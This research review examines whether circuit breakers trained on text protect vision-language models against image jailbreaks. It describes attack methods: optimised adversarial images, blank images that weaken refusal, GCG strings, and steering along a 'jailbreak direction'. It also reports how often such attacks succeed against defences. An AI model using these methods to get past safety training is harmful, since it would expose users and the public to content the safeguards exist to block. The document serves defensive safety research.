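If all four hold, a circuit breaker that stops an answer to a text attack will also stop that answer when the attack uses an image.

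The argument covers only text answers, so it would not apply to a harmful image that a model generates. This doesn't matter for models that can only write text, but not every early-fusion model is limited to text, since Rando and colleagues note that this design also allows a model to produce images.

Developers have some choice over where the breaker acts. When Zou and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT on data that included images, they froze the image encoder and the projection layer, put adapters only in layers 14 to 16 of the language model, and applied the rerouting loss only to the text after the image, not to the image tokens themselves. It is an empirical question whether information from the image has taken a form that the breaker affects by the time it reaches those layers.

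The claim that the attacker has no other route is also empirical. It is the hardest to support because it concerns every possible attack, so tests can refute it but can't establish it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives one reason to doubt it. In that study, shifting models' activations in either of two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, made them refuse harmless requests. More than one internal state can therefore lead to refusal, and the same may be true of harmful answers.

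There is a partial reply for models like LLaVA. An input-embedding attack can use any input vectors, whereas an optimised image can produce only those that the encoder and projection layer can output. An optimised image is therefore a restricted form of an attack that circuit breakers mostly stopped in Zou and colleagues' tests on text models. The comparison is rough, because an image fills hundreds of positions in the sequence and training on images also changes the language model. The argument also depends on the original test being sound, and other researchers later had much more success with input-embedding attacks.

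### Do text and images share representations?

Most of the independent evidence concerns the premise that the model represents the same content in much the same way, whether it came from text or an image. This evidence applies only indirectly to circuit breakers, because most studies compare image tokens with text tokens, whereas the breaker acts mainly on the words that the model reads and writes. The words of a harmful answer are text tokens whether the request came as text or an image, so they could have similar representations even if the image tokens were quite different. Similar representations of image and text tokens would support the premise, but the premise doesn't strictly require them.

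Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another, even when one is an image and the other is text. They ran 1,000 photos and their captions through LLaVA and Chameleon, and compared the cosine similarity between each photo's representation and its caption's with the average for mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones in both models, although neither model's training rewarded this directly.

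They also showed Chameleon an image with two colours and replaced its representations of one colour with a vector computed from the words for the old colour and a new one. Chameleon then tended to report the new colour. They changed only one of the two colours to check that the model wasn't simply repeating the inserted word. This is better evidence than similarity alone, because it shows that the later layers can use a representation taken from text as if it had come from the image. However, naming a colour is a very simple task.

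Circuit breakers usually act in the middle layers, so it matters in which layers image and text representations converge. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only a linear connection between them. They then used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the language model's text activations. These tools break activations down into features people can interpret. The image representations gradually came to fit the text features, converging with them in the middle-to-later layers. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found a similar pattern even between separate vision and language models, whose representations predicted each other better in their middle and later layers.

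More recent work suggests that the overlap can begin at a much earlier layer. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took the representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and optimised an image until its own representation at that layer pointed in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. Given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the layer-1 images made for animals, activities and seasons. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Many of the images contained the written name of the concept instead of a picture of it, which suggests that Gemma's representations link writing inside images with ordinary text from the earliest layers, an encouraging sign for a defence against typographic images.

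In the same study, recognition fell to almost nothing at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma's 34, which weakens the case because developers put circuit breakers at layers like these. InternVL 3, the other model tested, did not show this drop. An unrecognisable image also doesn't prove that the representations differ, because the optimisation may have failed. But the method produced almost nothing recognisable for famous people or nationalities at any layer. None of its categories concerned harm, so evidence about concepts such as zebras may not carry over to harmful ones such as fraud.

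Comparing image and text representations at the same layer can also understate their overlap. *LatentLens* (2026) found that image tokens at the language model's input often resemble text representations from layers 8 or 16 more than those from the input layer. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that late convergence doesn't occur in all language models. It may also depend on how the image enters the model. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), image tokens placed in the text sequence merged with the text representations by the final layers, while images fed in layer by layer stayed separate throughout.

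### Steering image inputs with vectors from text

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations. If a vector computed only from text also works when the input is an image, the model is using that direction for both text and images.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took steering vectors from text-only language models and added them to vision-language models built on those language models. Accuracy on questions about where objects are in a picture rose by up to 7.3 percentage points. The vectors therefore still worked after the training on images. But much of the gain came from steering the text tokens. On PaliGemma2-10B, the best method raised accuracy from 79.3% to 83.3% when applied to the text tokens, but lowered it to 78.7% when applied only to the image tokens.

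In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six emotions from written stories. They added these vectors only to the image tokens while three models processed photos of faces. The models' readings of the faces shifted towards the added emotion, about as much as with vectors computed from images. Yet the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

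This result shows that a direction learned from text is enough to change how a model reads an image. It is harder to interpret for circuit breakers than for steering, because a circuit breaker trained on text protects against image attacks only if disrupting the representation that text produces also disrupts the one that an image produces. If the two representations point in largely different directions, the one from the image might remain intact.

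Zeng and colleagues studied three models that, like Chameleon, handle image and text tokens in one stream. In UniAR, on average, vectors from text affected generated images 84% as much as vectors from images did, and vectors from images affected generated text 74% as much as vectors from text did. Transfer from images to text was more mixed in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Their image tokens, like Chameleon's, come from a network trained to reconstruct pixels, whereas UniAR's come from an encoder already matched to language. The experiment also tested images that the models generated, not images they were shown, so it supports the case for early fusion only indirectly.

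The closest evidence to safety comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They computed a refusal direction from text alone and amplified it in three vision-language models as these captioned safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the models refused the unsafe images more often than the safe ones. But they also refused many safe images, and at layer 10 of Gemma 3 they refused 96.4% of them. The reason was that images of any kind already pushed the activations towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average activation for plain coloured images:

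h_centred = h − μ_neutral

After this correction, unsafe images moved towards refusal and safe ones away from it. The full method, which also adjusts how strongly it steers, increased Qwen3-VL's refusals on a test of video jailbreaks by 59.4%, again without any harmful images or video to learn from.

A text-only circuit breaker has no such correction. Its retain set contains no images, so nothing in training prevents it from garbling answers about harmless images. Another difference is that a circuit breaker disrupts the representation behind a harmful answer, which is distinct from refusal.

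In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing whether disrupting something learned from text also affects image inputs. They used text to find neurons that drive refusal in ten vision-language models, an average of 88 per model. Disabling these neurons substantially reduced refusals whether the request came with a harmful photo, a harmless one, a picture of text or no image. This supports the bottleneck argument, at least for refusals, but the study also found that safety signals from images were much more spread out than those from text.

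### What the view predicts

If the argument is right, a text-only circuit breaker should protect against images about as well as it protects against text. Several text attacks still succeeded more than 10% of the time on Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, so a similar rate for optimised images would be consistent with the argument, while a rate close to the undefended model's would contradict it.

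Adding images to the training set should also bring little benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues go further, saying that it brings none and that developers should focus on text that covers more kinds of harm. Their results on two LLaVA models are consistent with this. A fair test would train two circuit breakers on the same harmful answers, one with images and one without. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the harms covered rather than the images.

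Finally, failures should occur only where the training data didn't cover the harmful output, and they should be the same for text and images. If a circuit breaker trained on weapons lets through a picture that asks for help with fraud, it should let through the written request too. A model that blocks a written request but gives the same harmful answer when the request appears in a picture would be a counterexample. In its strongest form, the prediction includes attacks that combine a harmless image with harmless text to make a harmful request. The circuit breaker should stop these attacks if its training covered the harmful answer, even though nothing in the training set looks like such an input.

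## The case that safety learned from text does not carry over

Ordinary refusal training is a discouraging precedent for circuit breakers. Language models such as Vicuna learn from text to refuse harmful requests. When developers turn them into vision-language models, the resulting models still refuse most harmful requests in text, but often answer the same requests when the prompt includes an image, even if the image shows nothing harmful.

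One explanation is that an image moves the model's representations out of the region that safety training covered. The refusal mechanism is still there, but the new representations may not trigger it. A circuit breaker trained only on text could fail in the same way, because its training doesn't control what happens to representations outside that region.

### What a blank image does

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, ShareGPT4V. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model doesn't need to answer the request. They varied what came with the request. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the replies, and the table shows the share it judged unsafe.

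| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and a written caption of the image | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and the original image | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

These models still refuse nearly all of the requests when they are given as text, so training on images can't have erased their refusals. A caption weakens those refusals only a little, while a blank image weakens them a lot, so the content of the picture isn't the main problem. Adding an image had a smaller effect on a set of 330 written jailbreaks, where a photo raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 12.7% to 21.5%.

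Liu and colleagues also plotted the representation of the last token of each prompt. Prompts with an image formed a separate cluster from those without one. This doesn't prove that the shift causes unsafe answers, because any image has to change the representations somehow. To test the cause, they tried to reverse the shift with a method called cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM):

h_corrected = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

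Here h_image, h_text and h_blank are the representations of the request with its image, with no image, and with a blank image. The bracketed term estimates the change from having an image to having none, so adding it should remove the general effect of having an image while keeping what this particular image shows. α sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 generally worked well.

Applying CMRM at every layer cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%. The model's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%.

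Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results when they tested CMRM on the same model in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. The model's ScienceQA score fell from 64.0% to 45.2%, and its ASR on HADES, a set of harmful requests paired with related images, fell only from 84.9% to 74.5%. CMRM did better on another model, ShareGPT4V, where it cut the ASR on MM-SafetyBench, a similar set, from 73.1% to 12.3%.

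Wei and colleagues were comparing CMRM with their own method, so they may have tuned CMRM less carefully. But if CMRM can damage a model this badly, some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues measured may come from broken answers instead of restored refusals. Liu and colleagues' table is good evidence that images weaken refusal, but the improvement from CMRM is less convincing evidence of why.

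### Recognising harm without refusing

Wei and colleagues argue that when a model answers a harmful request accompanied by an image, it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. They point out that evidence for the other explanation, that the image stops the model from recognizing the harm, came from tests that moved the harmful part of the request from the text into the image. This also changes the wording, so the image may not have caused the difference. They therefore kept the harmful request in the text and added an image.

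They sorted prompts into harmless ones, harmful ones that the model refused, and harmful ones that it answered. In the middle and later layers of three models, linear classifiers could tell the three groups apart almost perfectly. If the models had mistaken the successful jailbreaks for harmless prompts, those two groups would have been mixed together.

The classifiers are weaker evidence than their accuracy suggests. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset, so the classifiers may have partly learned differences in style. Wei and colleagues also report that many jailbroken answers contain safety warnings, but their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are also common in harmless answers.

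Their intervention is more persuasive. At each layer they computed a "jailbreak direction" d, a vector of length 1 pointing from the average refused prompt to the average jailbroken one. If Δh is the change in the representation when the image is added, the part of the change along this direction is:

s = Δh · d

Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes this part if it makes up enough of the total change:

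h_corrected = h − s·d, if s/‖Δh‖ > 0.2

Suppose an image changes the representation by (3, 4) and d is (1, 0). Then s is 3 and the ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, so JRS-Rem subtracts (3, 0). The remaining change of (0, 4) can still carry information about what the image shows. For harmless prompts the ratio is typically below 0.1, so JRS-Rem subtracts nothing.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the ASR on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large part along a random direction left it at 84.2%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision and language, barely changed (32.1 to 31.6), whereas CMRM had halved it. Conversely, pushing refused prompts along the jailbreak direction turned 68% to 80% of them into successful jailbreaks, depending on the strength of the push, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

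So most of the shift that an image causes seems harmless, and one component does the damage. This component was much the same for different kinds of harm. A direction computed from requests about a single category, such as animal cruelty or privacy violations, worked nearly as well as the general direction on the other four categories in HADES.

JRS-Rem was less effective when only the image revealed the harm. On a version of HADES with harmless text, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 67.0% to 35.3%. The model may fail to recognise some of these requests as harmful, in which case the method has less to restore.

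### Does the problem persist in newer models?

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models resist these attacks much better. Wei and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, with no added defence, gave harmful answers to only 2.4% to 7.0% of requests across three test sets. In these tests, however, the harmful request was still in the text.

Newer models do worse when the request itself arrives in an image. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, tested three models that accept text, images and audio. The largest, Qwen3-Omni-30B, gave harmful answers to 83.8% of the requests in the image part of their benchmark.

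Guo and colleagues computed a refusal direction r from text. They also computed a drift direction g by averaging the difference between text requests and the same requests in another form, then removing any part that pointed along r. Refused and answered requests differed along r in every form, which agrees with D'Incà and colleagues' finding that text and images share a refusal direction. But the further an input drifted along g, the more the two groups overlapped and the more often the model gave a harmful answer. Text and images can therefore share a refusal direction that still works poorly on images.

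They then subtracted some of the drift:

h_corrected = h − λg

Because g is at right angles to r, this doesn't directly push the model towards refusal. Yet the representations moved towards refusal in later layers, much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. This is the expected result if the refusal mechanism is intact and the drift interferes with it. Large values of λ also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so the resulting defence, ReGap, adjusts the strength for each input according to how strongly refusal recovers.

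ReGap corrects an average drift, but this doesn't solve the problem for every model. It lowered Qwen3-Omni-30B's ASR on image requests from 83.8% to 48.5%. On MM-SafetyBench, which ReGap did not use to estimate the drift, the smallest model's ASR fell from 76.8% to 14.2%, but that of MiniCPM-o 4.5 fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the refusal mechanism survives but isn't triggered. The researchers took directions from harmful text that Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B reliably refused, and added them to the representations of risky image-text combinations that the models had failed to refuse. Many of these directions made refusal substantially more likely.

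### How much of the machinery do text and images share?

If a model handles text and images with different parts, changing the parts that handle text may have little effect on how it handles images. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, measured how much these parts overlap in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. They use "circuit", a term unrelated to circuit breakers, to mean a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task.

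The researchers gave the models five simple tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In one, the model counted objects in either a list of words or a picture. They found the circuit for each version and compared the two separately for each part of the prompt. They also swapped parts of the circuits to test whether each version's components would work in the other. In the table, 0% means no more overlap than expected by chance, and 100% means identical components.

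| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Can the components be swapped? |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | Almost none | No |
| The question | 12% | Yes |
| The last position, where the answer begins | 38% | Yes |

The models therefore use mostly different components for text and images, but outside the image those components function similarly. This result can be used to argue both for and against the view that safety learned from text carries over to images.

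Nikankin and colleagues also compared image tokens with the matching text tokens at each layer. The two became more similar mostly in later layers, after information from the image had passed into the rest of the prompt. To check whether this delay mattered, they copied image representations from later layers back into earlier ones. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. The best layers to copy between varied widely. For counting, copying worked best from layer 36 to layer 5 in Gemma 3 12B, and from layer 20 to layer 15 in Qwen2-VL.

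### What this means for a breaker at layers 10 and 20

Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B and at layer 16 of their vision-language model. Both models have 32 layers, so these are about 30%, 60% and 50% of the way through. If image tokens align with text as slowly in these models as in those that Nikankin and colleagues studied, an image token at layer 10 may still be quite unlike text, and a change learned from text could fail to affect it. A change at layer 20 would be more likely to affect it, with layer 16 in between.

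Moving the breaker to the last few layers wouldn't necessarily help, because safety seems to depend heavily on the middle ones. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, found that harmful and harmless inputs were easiest to tell apart at layer 17 of LLaVA-OneVision. Disabling layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL made attacks more successful. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that image and text representations are poorly aligned in the layers that activate the model's safety mechanism. Safety improved most when text representations were added to image representations in those layers.

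Intervening only in the middle layers may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues applied CMRM to all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 4.3% of replies were unsafe, compared with 16.9% when they applied it only to layers 5 to 24.

But the late alignment of image tokens is a weaker objection to circuit breakers if the breaker acts only on the text after the image, as in Zou and colleagues' vision-language model. The relevant rows of the table above are then the last two, where the components could be swapped.

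The adapters change whole weight matrices, but text-only training measures their effect only on the components that text uses. A harmful answer to an image might still escape the defence if it relies on other components. Nikankin and colleagues' tasks were harmless and had one-word answers, so nobody knows whether the same pattern holds while a model writes a page of instructions.

### Building the defence from images

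If safety learned from text doesn't carry over to images, an obvious remedy is to build the defence using images. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) did this in *Steering Away from Harm* with ASTRA, which steers the model away from a direction found with 16 optimised images. To find the 15 tokens in each image that most affected the probability of a compliant reply, they hid random sets of image tokens and measured how that probability changed. The direction, called the steering vector, is the average difference between the model's activations with and without those 15 tokens.

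ASTRA changes only the activations of newly written tokens:

h_corrected = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h₀ is the average activation over many inputs. The more closely the current activation's difference from that average points towards v, the more ASTRA subtracts. If the difference points away from v, the cosine is negative and ASTRA subtracts nothing.

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with steering vectors made from text. The table shows the range of attack success rates for optimised images at four attack strengths. HarmBench's classifier judged whether the attacks succeeded.

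| Source of the steering vector | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45–54% | 67–76% |
| Written jailbreaks | 34–43% | 65–75% |
| Written refusals and compliant answers | 16–23% | 22–53% |
| Selected tokens of attack images (ASTRA) | 9–15% | 5–18% |

The paper concludes that text and image jailbreaks work by different mechanisms. In support of this, the steering vector derived from written jailbreaks had almost no effect on Qwen2-VL. The result for the vector derived from written refusals fits less well, because that vector stopped many of the image attacks. The paper objects that steering towards refusal also makes the model refuse harmless requests. This is a fair criticism of the vector as a defence, but it doesn't show that the vector fails to transfer from text to images.

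Much of ASTRA's advantage seems to come from choosing the right tokens, and not just from using images. When Wang and colleagues made a vector from the whole attack image instead of the selected tokens, the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL was 23% to 47%. The vector made from written refusals gave a lower rate at three of the four attack strengths.

ASTRA also has trouble with transfer. On Qwen2-VL, the version built from optimised images lowered the ASR of typographic images only from 38.8% to 33.8%, though on LLaVA-1.5 the ASR fell from 22.5% to 6.3%. Attackers who knew about ASTRA and optimised their images against it still succeeded 58% to 69% of the time on Qwen2-VL.

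Fu and colleagues' method, CARE, uses both text and images. It collects activations from the most influential image and text tokens in harmful and harmless examples, then looks for directions u in which the harmful activations vary much more than the harmless ones. These are the directions that maximise

(uᵀ C_m u) / (uᵀ C_b u)

where C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless activations. If the harmful activations have a variance of 8 in some direction and the harmless ones a variance of 2, the ratio is 4. CARE keeps the 256 directions with the highest ratios and removes them from the activations as the model runs, replacing them with a little of the average harmless activation. It does this separately with directions from images and from text, then mixes the two results, giving more weight to whichever made the larger change.

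Fu and colleagues report that CARE cut the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of image jailbreaks from between 25% and 40% to below 10%. The supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* compares CARE with ASTRA on Qwen2.5-VL. Against one strong attack with the smallest changes to the pixels, the ASR was 60.6% with no defence, 17.5% with ASTRA and 11.2% with CARE. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts rose from 15.1% to 21.9%. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that covering both text and images caused the difference in results.

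### The reply: refusals depend on the request, circuit breakers on the answer

Supporters of circuit breakers can accept nearly all of this evidence and still expect text-only training to work. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary refusal training, in which the model has to react to the request. Liu et al., Wei et al. and Guo et al. all measured representations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to refuse or comply. A circuit breaker can also act later, on the harmful answer, which resembles the text it was trained on.

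Wei and colleagues' results even support this reply. If a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful, a circuit breaker can act on that representation.

The reply is incomplete, because the image also influences every token of the answer, so the shift might persist throughout. ASTRA also acts on the answer, and it still worked better with vectors from images than from text, which is some reason to worry. But the text vectors in that comparison came from refusals and jailbreak prompts, not from long harmful answers like those that circuit breakers train on.

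### Where the two views disagree

If the representation gap also weakens circuit breakers, a circuit breaker trained only on text should block a harmful request in text but often allow the same request when an image comes with it. Even a blank image should weaken the protection, so this is easy to test without optimised images. If the breaker works equally well with and without the blank image, the gap that undermines refusal training probably doesn't matter much for circuit breakers.

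The failures should also become more common as the image moves the representations further from those of text. Reversing this shift with a method such as JRS-Rem or ReGap should restore the breaker's protection without retraining.

Adding images to the training set should also help considerably, even if its harmful answers stay the same. Chakraborty and colleagues, by contrast, expect no benefit.

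## What tests of circuit breakers against attack images found

Two published experiments have attacked circuit-breaker models with optimised images. Zou and colleagues defended a LLaVA-type model and cut the attack success rate from 91.0% to 14.3%. Rando and colleagues defended Chameleon and cut the rate from about 70% to between 0% and 4%. Only the Chameleon experiment trained the circuit breaker on text alone, so it is the only test of whether protection transfers from text to images.

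### LLaVA-NeXT, trained on text and images

Zou and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an adapter-based model built on Mistral-7B. To create harmful training examples that included pictures, they took photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and had a LLaVA model describe each one in detail. An uncensored language model then used the descriptions to write harmful requests related to the pictures, along with answers that complied. They also added LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of ordinary conversations about images, to the retain set. Training alternated between text examples and image examples at every step.

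Half of the training steps therefore showed the model pictures. The paper reports no version trained on text alone, so it doesn't show how much the pictures contributed. The experiment does test whether training on ordinary photographs protects against optimised images, which is a more modest kind of generalisation than generalising from text to images.

The test set had 133 pairs of an image and a harmful prompt that refers to it, 54 from HarmBench and 79 from MM-SafetyBench. The researchers kept the most plainly harmful requests. They left out, for example, requests to solve CAPTCHAs and requests for legal or financial advice, where the main danger is a wrong answer. The attacker had white-box access, could change each colour value in the image by up to 32 on a 0–255 scale, and tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. People labelled the replies.

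For comparison, the researchers also tested the undefended model with a safety prompt, a one-sentence instruction, placed before each request, to refuse unsafe questions and explain why. The last two columns give scores on MMMU, which tests knowledge and reasoning with images, and LLaVA-Wild, which tests conversation about images.

| Model | ASR, original images | ASR, optimised images | MMMU | LLaVA-Wild |
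|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.4% | 91.0% | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| With safety prompt | 12.0% | 96.2% | 33.8 | 75.9 |
| With circuit breaker | 2.3% | 14.3% | 34.2 | 79.3 |

Most of the drop from 91.0% to 14.3% came from the circuit breaker stopping the model from answering requests that needed no attack. The undefended model already complied with 103 of the 133 requests when the images were unaltered, and optimising the images raised this only to 121.

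A better measure of resistance to the attack is how many previously refused requests the model answers under attack. With the safety prompt, the model complied with 16 of 133 requests before the attack and 128 after it, so the optimised images produced a net increase of 112 out of the 117 it had refused. With the circuit breaker, it complied with 3 before and 19 after, a net increase of 16 out of 130. The attack was clearly strong enough to defeat an instruction to refuse, and the circuit breaker resisted it far better. Even so, the model with the circuit breaker gave about six times as many harmful answers under attack as without it (19 of 133, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 21%).

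The 14.3% is also close to the 15.7% that the input-embedding attack achieved on the text-only Mistral-7B with circuit breakers. This fits the idea that an optimised image is a restricted kind of embedding attack, but the two tests used different requests, judges and training data.

Zou and colleagues also broke the results down by type of harm. The counts in the table are inferred from the percentages they give, since only one set of whole numbers fits both those percentages and the total of 133. Each cell shows the number of harmful answers with the original images, then with the optimised ones.

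| Type of harm | Pairs | Undefended | With safety prompt | With circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 35 | 27 → 31 | 5 → 32 | 3 → 8 |
| Fraud | 27 | 25 → 26 | 3 → 27 | 0 → 5 |
| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 10 → 19 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Physical harm | 22 | 18 → 19 | 5 → 22 | 0 → 4 |
| Privacy violation | 15 | 14 → 14 | 2 → 15 | 0 → 1 |
| Economic harm | 7 | 4 → 7 | 1 → 7 | 0 → 1 |
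| Malware | 5 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

Most of the circuit breaker's failures were on requests involving illegal activity, fraud and physical harm. It stopped all 22 hate speech requests, which is meaningful because 20 of them got past the safety prompt. It also had no failures on malware, but that is very little evidence because there were only five requests.

Scores on the two capability benchmarks barely changed, and the circuit breaker lowered the LLaVA-Wild score less than the safety prompt did. But neither benchmark consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, whose answers a circuit breaker is most likely to garble. Zou and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only on their text models, so the effect on innocent questions about, say, a photo of a kitchen knife is unknown.

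### Chameleon, trained on text alone

Rando and colleagues used only text to add a circuit breaker to Chameleon-7B, the smaller of Meta's two early-fusion models. They tested on 80 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and set aside another 20 for making images that an attacker could reuse.

In the main test, the attacker had white-box access and made a separate image for each request, with no limit on distortion. The full text of the request accompanied the image. One AI judge decided whether each reply was harmful, and a second decided whether it was a refusal. The researchers also ran GCG, a text attack that searches for a string of tokens, on the same requests.

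They made the images in two ways, which the next part explains. The published rates are as follows.

| Attack | ASR, undefended | ASR, circuit breaker | Refusals, undefended | Refusals, circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Image, token-weight method | 71.3% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 66.2% |
| Image, embedding method | 70.0% | 3.8% | 16.3% | 64.6% |
| Text string (GCG) | 63.8% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% |

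On the undefended model, image attacks beat the text attack with roughly a third of the compute. With the circuit breaker, they did no better than text and possibly worse. The claim that training on text protects against image attacks is based on this result, which on its face supports it well. If the circuit breaker had learned nothing useful about images, the success rate of image attacks would have stayed near 70%.

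Every image attack here gave the model 1,024 image tokens, and the circuit breaker still stopped nearly all the attacks. So on Chameleon, at least, the presence of an image doesn't by itself disable the protection, as it would if any image, even a blank one, moved the model's representations out of reach of what it learned from text.

Rando and colleagues looked at one other defence, a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning prompts to which the model assigns low probability. GCG strings tend to look like nonsense and raise a prompt's average perplexity. Prompts with attack images had lower average perplexity than prompts with ordinary pictures, so such a filter would miss them. If circuit breakers trained only on text do work on images, they would stop attacks that this simpler defence misses.

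### A stand-in for the image tokeniser

Gradients can't pass through the tokeniser, which turns pictures into discrete tokens, so Rando and colleagues replaced it with a small differentiable network trained to imitate it.

The stand-in came in two versions. The embedding version produces vectors of the kind the language model takes as input, which don't have to match any real token. The token-weight version (the paper calls it "1-hot") spreads weight over the whole token vocabulary, so the model receives a blend of real token embeddings, which is closer to what the real tokeniser could produce.

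For the per-request attacks, the researchers optimised the images on the model with the circuit breaker already in place. This makes the test much more convincing, because optimised images rarely work on a model other than the one they were made for, and adding a circuit breaker changes the weights. Images optimised on the undefended model might have failed just because the weights were different.

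The researchers measured success with the stand-in still in place, so the model never processed these images through its own tokeniser. When they tried the real tokeniser on the undefended model, the token-weight images still worked on 38 of 80 requests (47.5%), but the embedding images failed every time. Someone who can only upload a picture file would therefore succeed against the undefended model 47.5% or 0% of the time, depending on the type of image, rather than 70%. The result still counts in the circuit breaker's favour, because the circuit breaker faced a wider range of inputs than picture files can produce and stopped almost all of them.

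However, gradients from a stand-in are only approximate, so an attack that relies on them may miss images that would work. Even on the undefended model, changing one setting of the token-weight stand-in moved the attack's success rate between 12.9% and 71.3%. Rando and colleagues warn that success can vary drastically with such choices, and they report no separate search for the best settings against the circuit breaker. Some of the drop from 71.3% to 0.0% could therefore come from settings that didn't suit the defended model.

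### Eighty requests, counted

The percentages are easier to judge as counts. "Neither" is what remains after subtracting the harmful replies and the refusals.

| Attack | Undefended: harmful / refused / neither | Circuit breaker: harmful / refused / neither |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 62 / 16 | 1 / 65 / 14 |
| Image, token-weight method | 57 / 11 / 12 | 0 / 53 / 27 |
| Image, embedding method | 56 / 13 / 11 | 3 / 51 / 25 |
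| Text string (GCG) | 51 / 18 / 11 | 8 / 30 / 42 |

The circuit breaker's embedding row adds up to 79 replies because 64.6% matches 51 out of 79 but no whole number out of 80. One reply was probably missing. The "neither" figures are minimums, since the two judges worked separately and could both flag the same reply. Elsewhere in the results, such overlap brings harmful replies and refusals to a total of 110%.

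Zero successes out of 80 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an attack works on a share p of all requests like these, the chance of seeing no successes in 80 tries is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/80) ≈ 0.045

So the interval runs from 0% to 4.5%. For the embedding images, which succeeded 3 times, it runs from about 1% to 11%, and for GCG, which succeeded 8 times, from about 4% to 19%. The gap between 8 and 0 is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.007), but the gap between 8 and 3 easily could be (p ≈ 0.2). These intervals reflect only chance in which requests the benchmark contains, and don't measure how a better attack would do.

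With the circuit breaker in place, the judge counted 53 of 80 replies to the token-weight images as refusals, up from 11 on the undefended model. This is the most surprising result in the table, because a circuit breaker is supposed to disrupt a harmful answer, which should produce gibberish. Unless the judge mistook a lot of gibberish for refusals, most of these attacks failed before the model began to comply, and the model refused as it would have with no attack.

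There are at least two possible explanations for the images' lower success rate. The circuit breaker may disrupt the processing that leads to compliance so early that no image can make the model likely to begin by agreeing. Or the optimisation may have worked badly on the changed model, leaving the breaker little to stop. The GCG results give some support to the second explanation. GCG, a text attack, brought refusals down to 30 against the same defended model, so it overcame refusal more often than the images did and was a harder test of the breaker's own mechanism. If so, the images' lower success rate reflects a weaker attack as well as a good defence.

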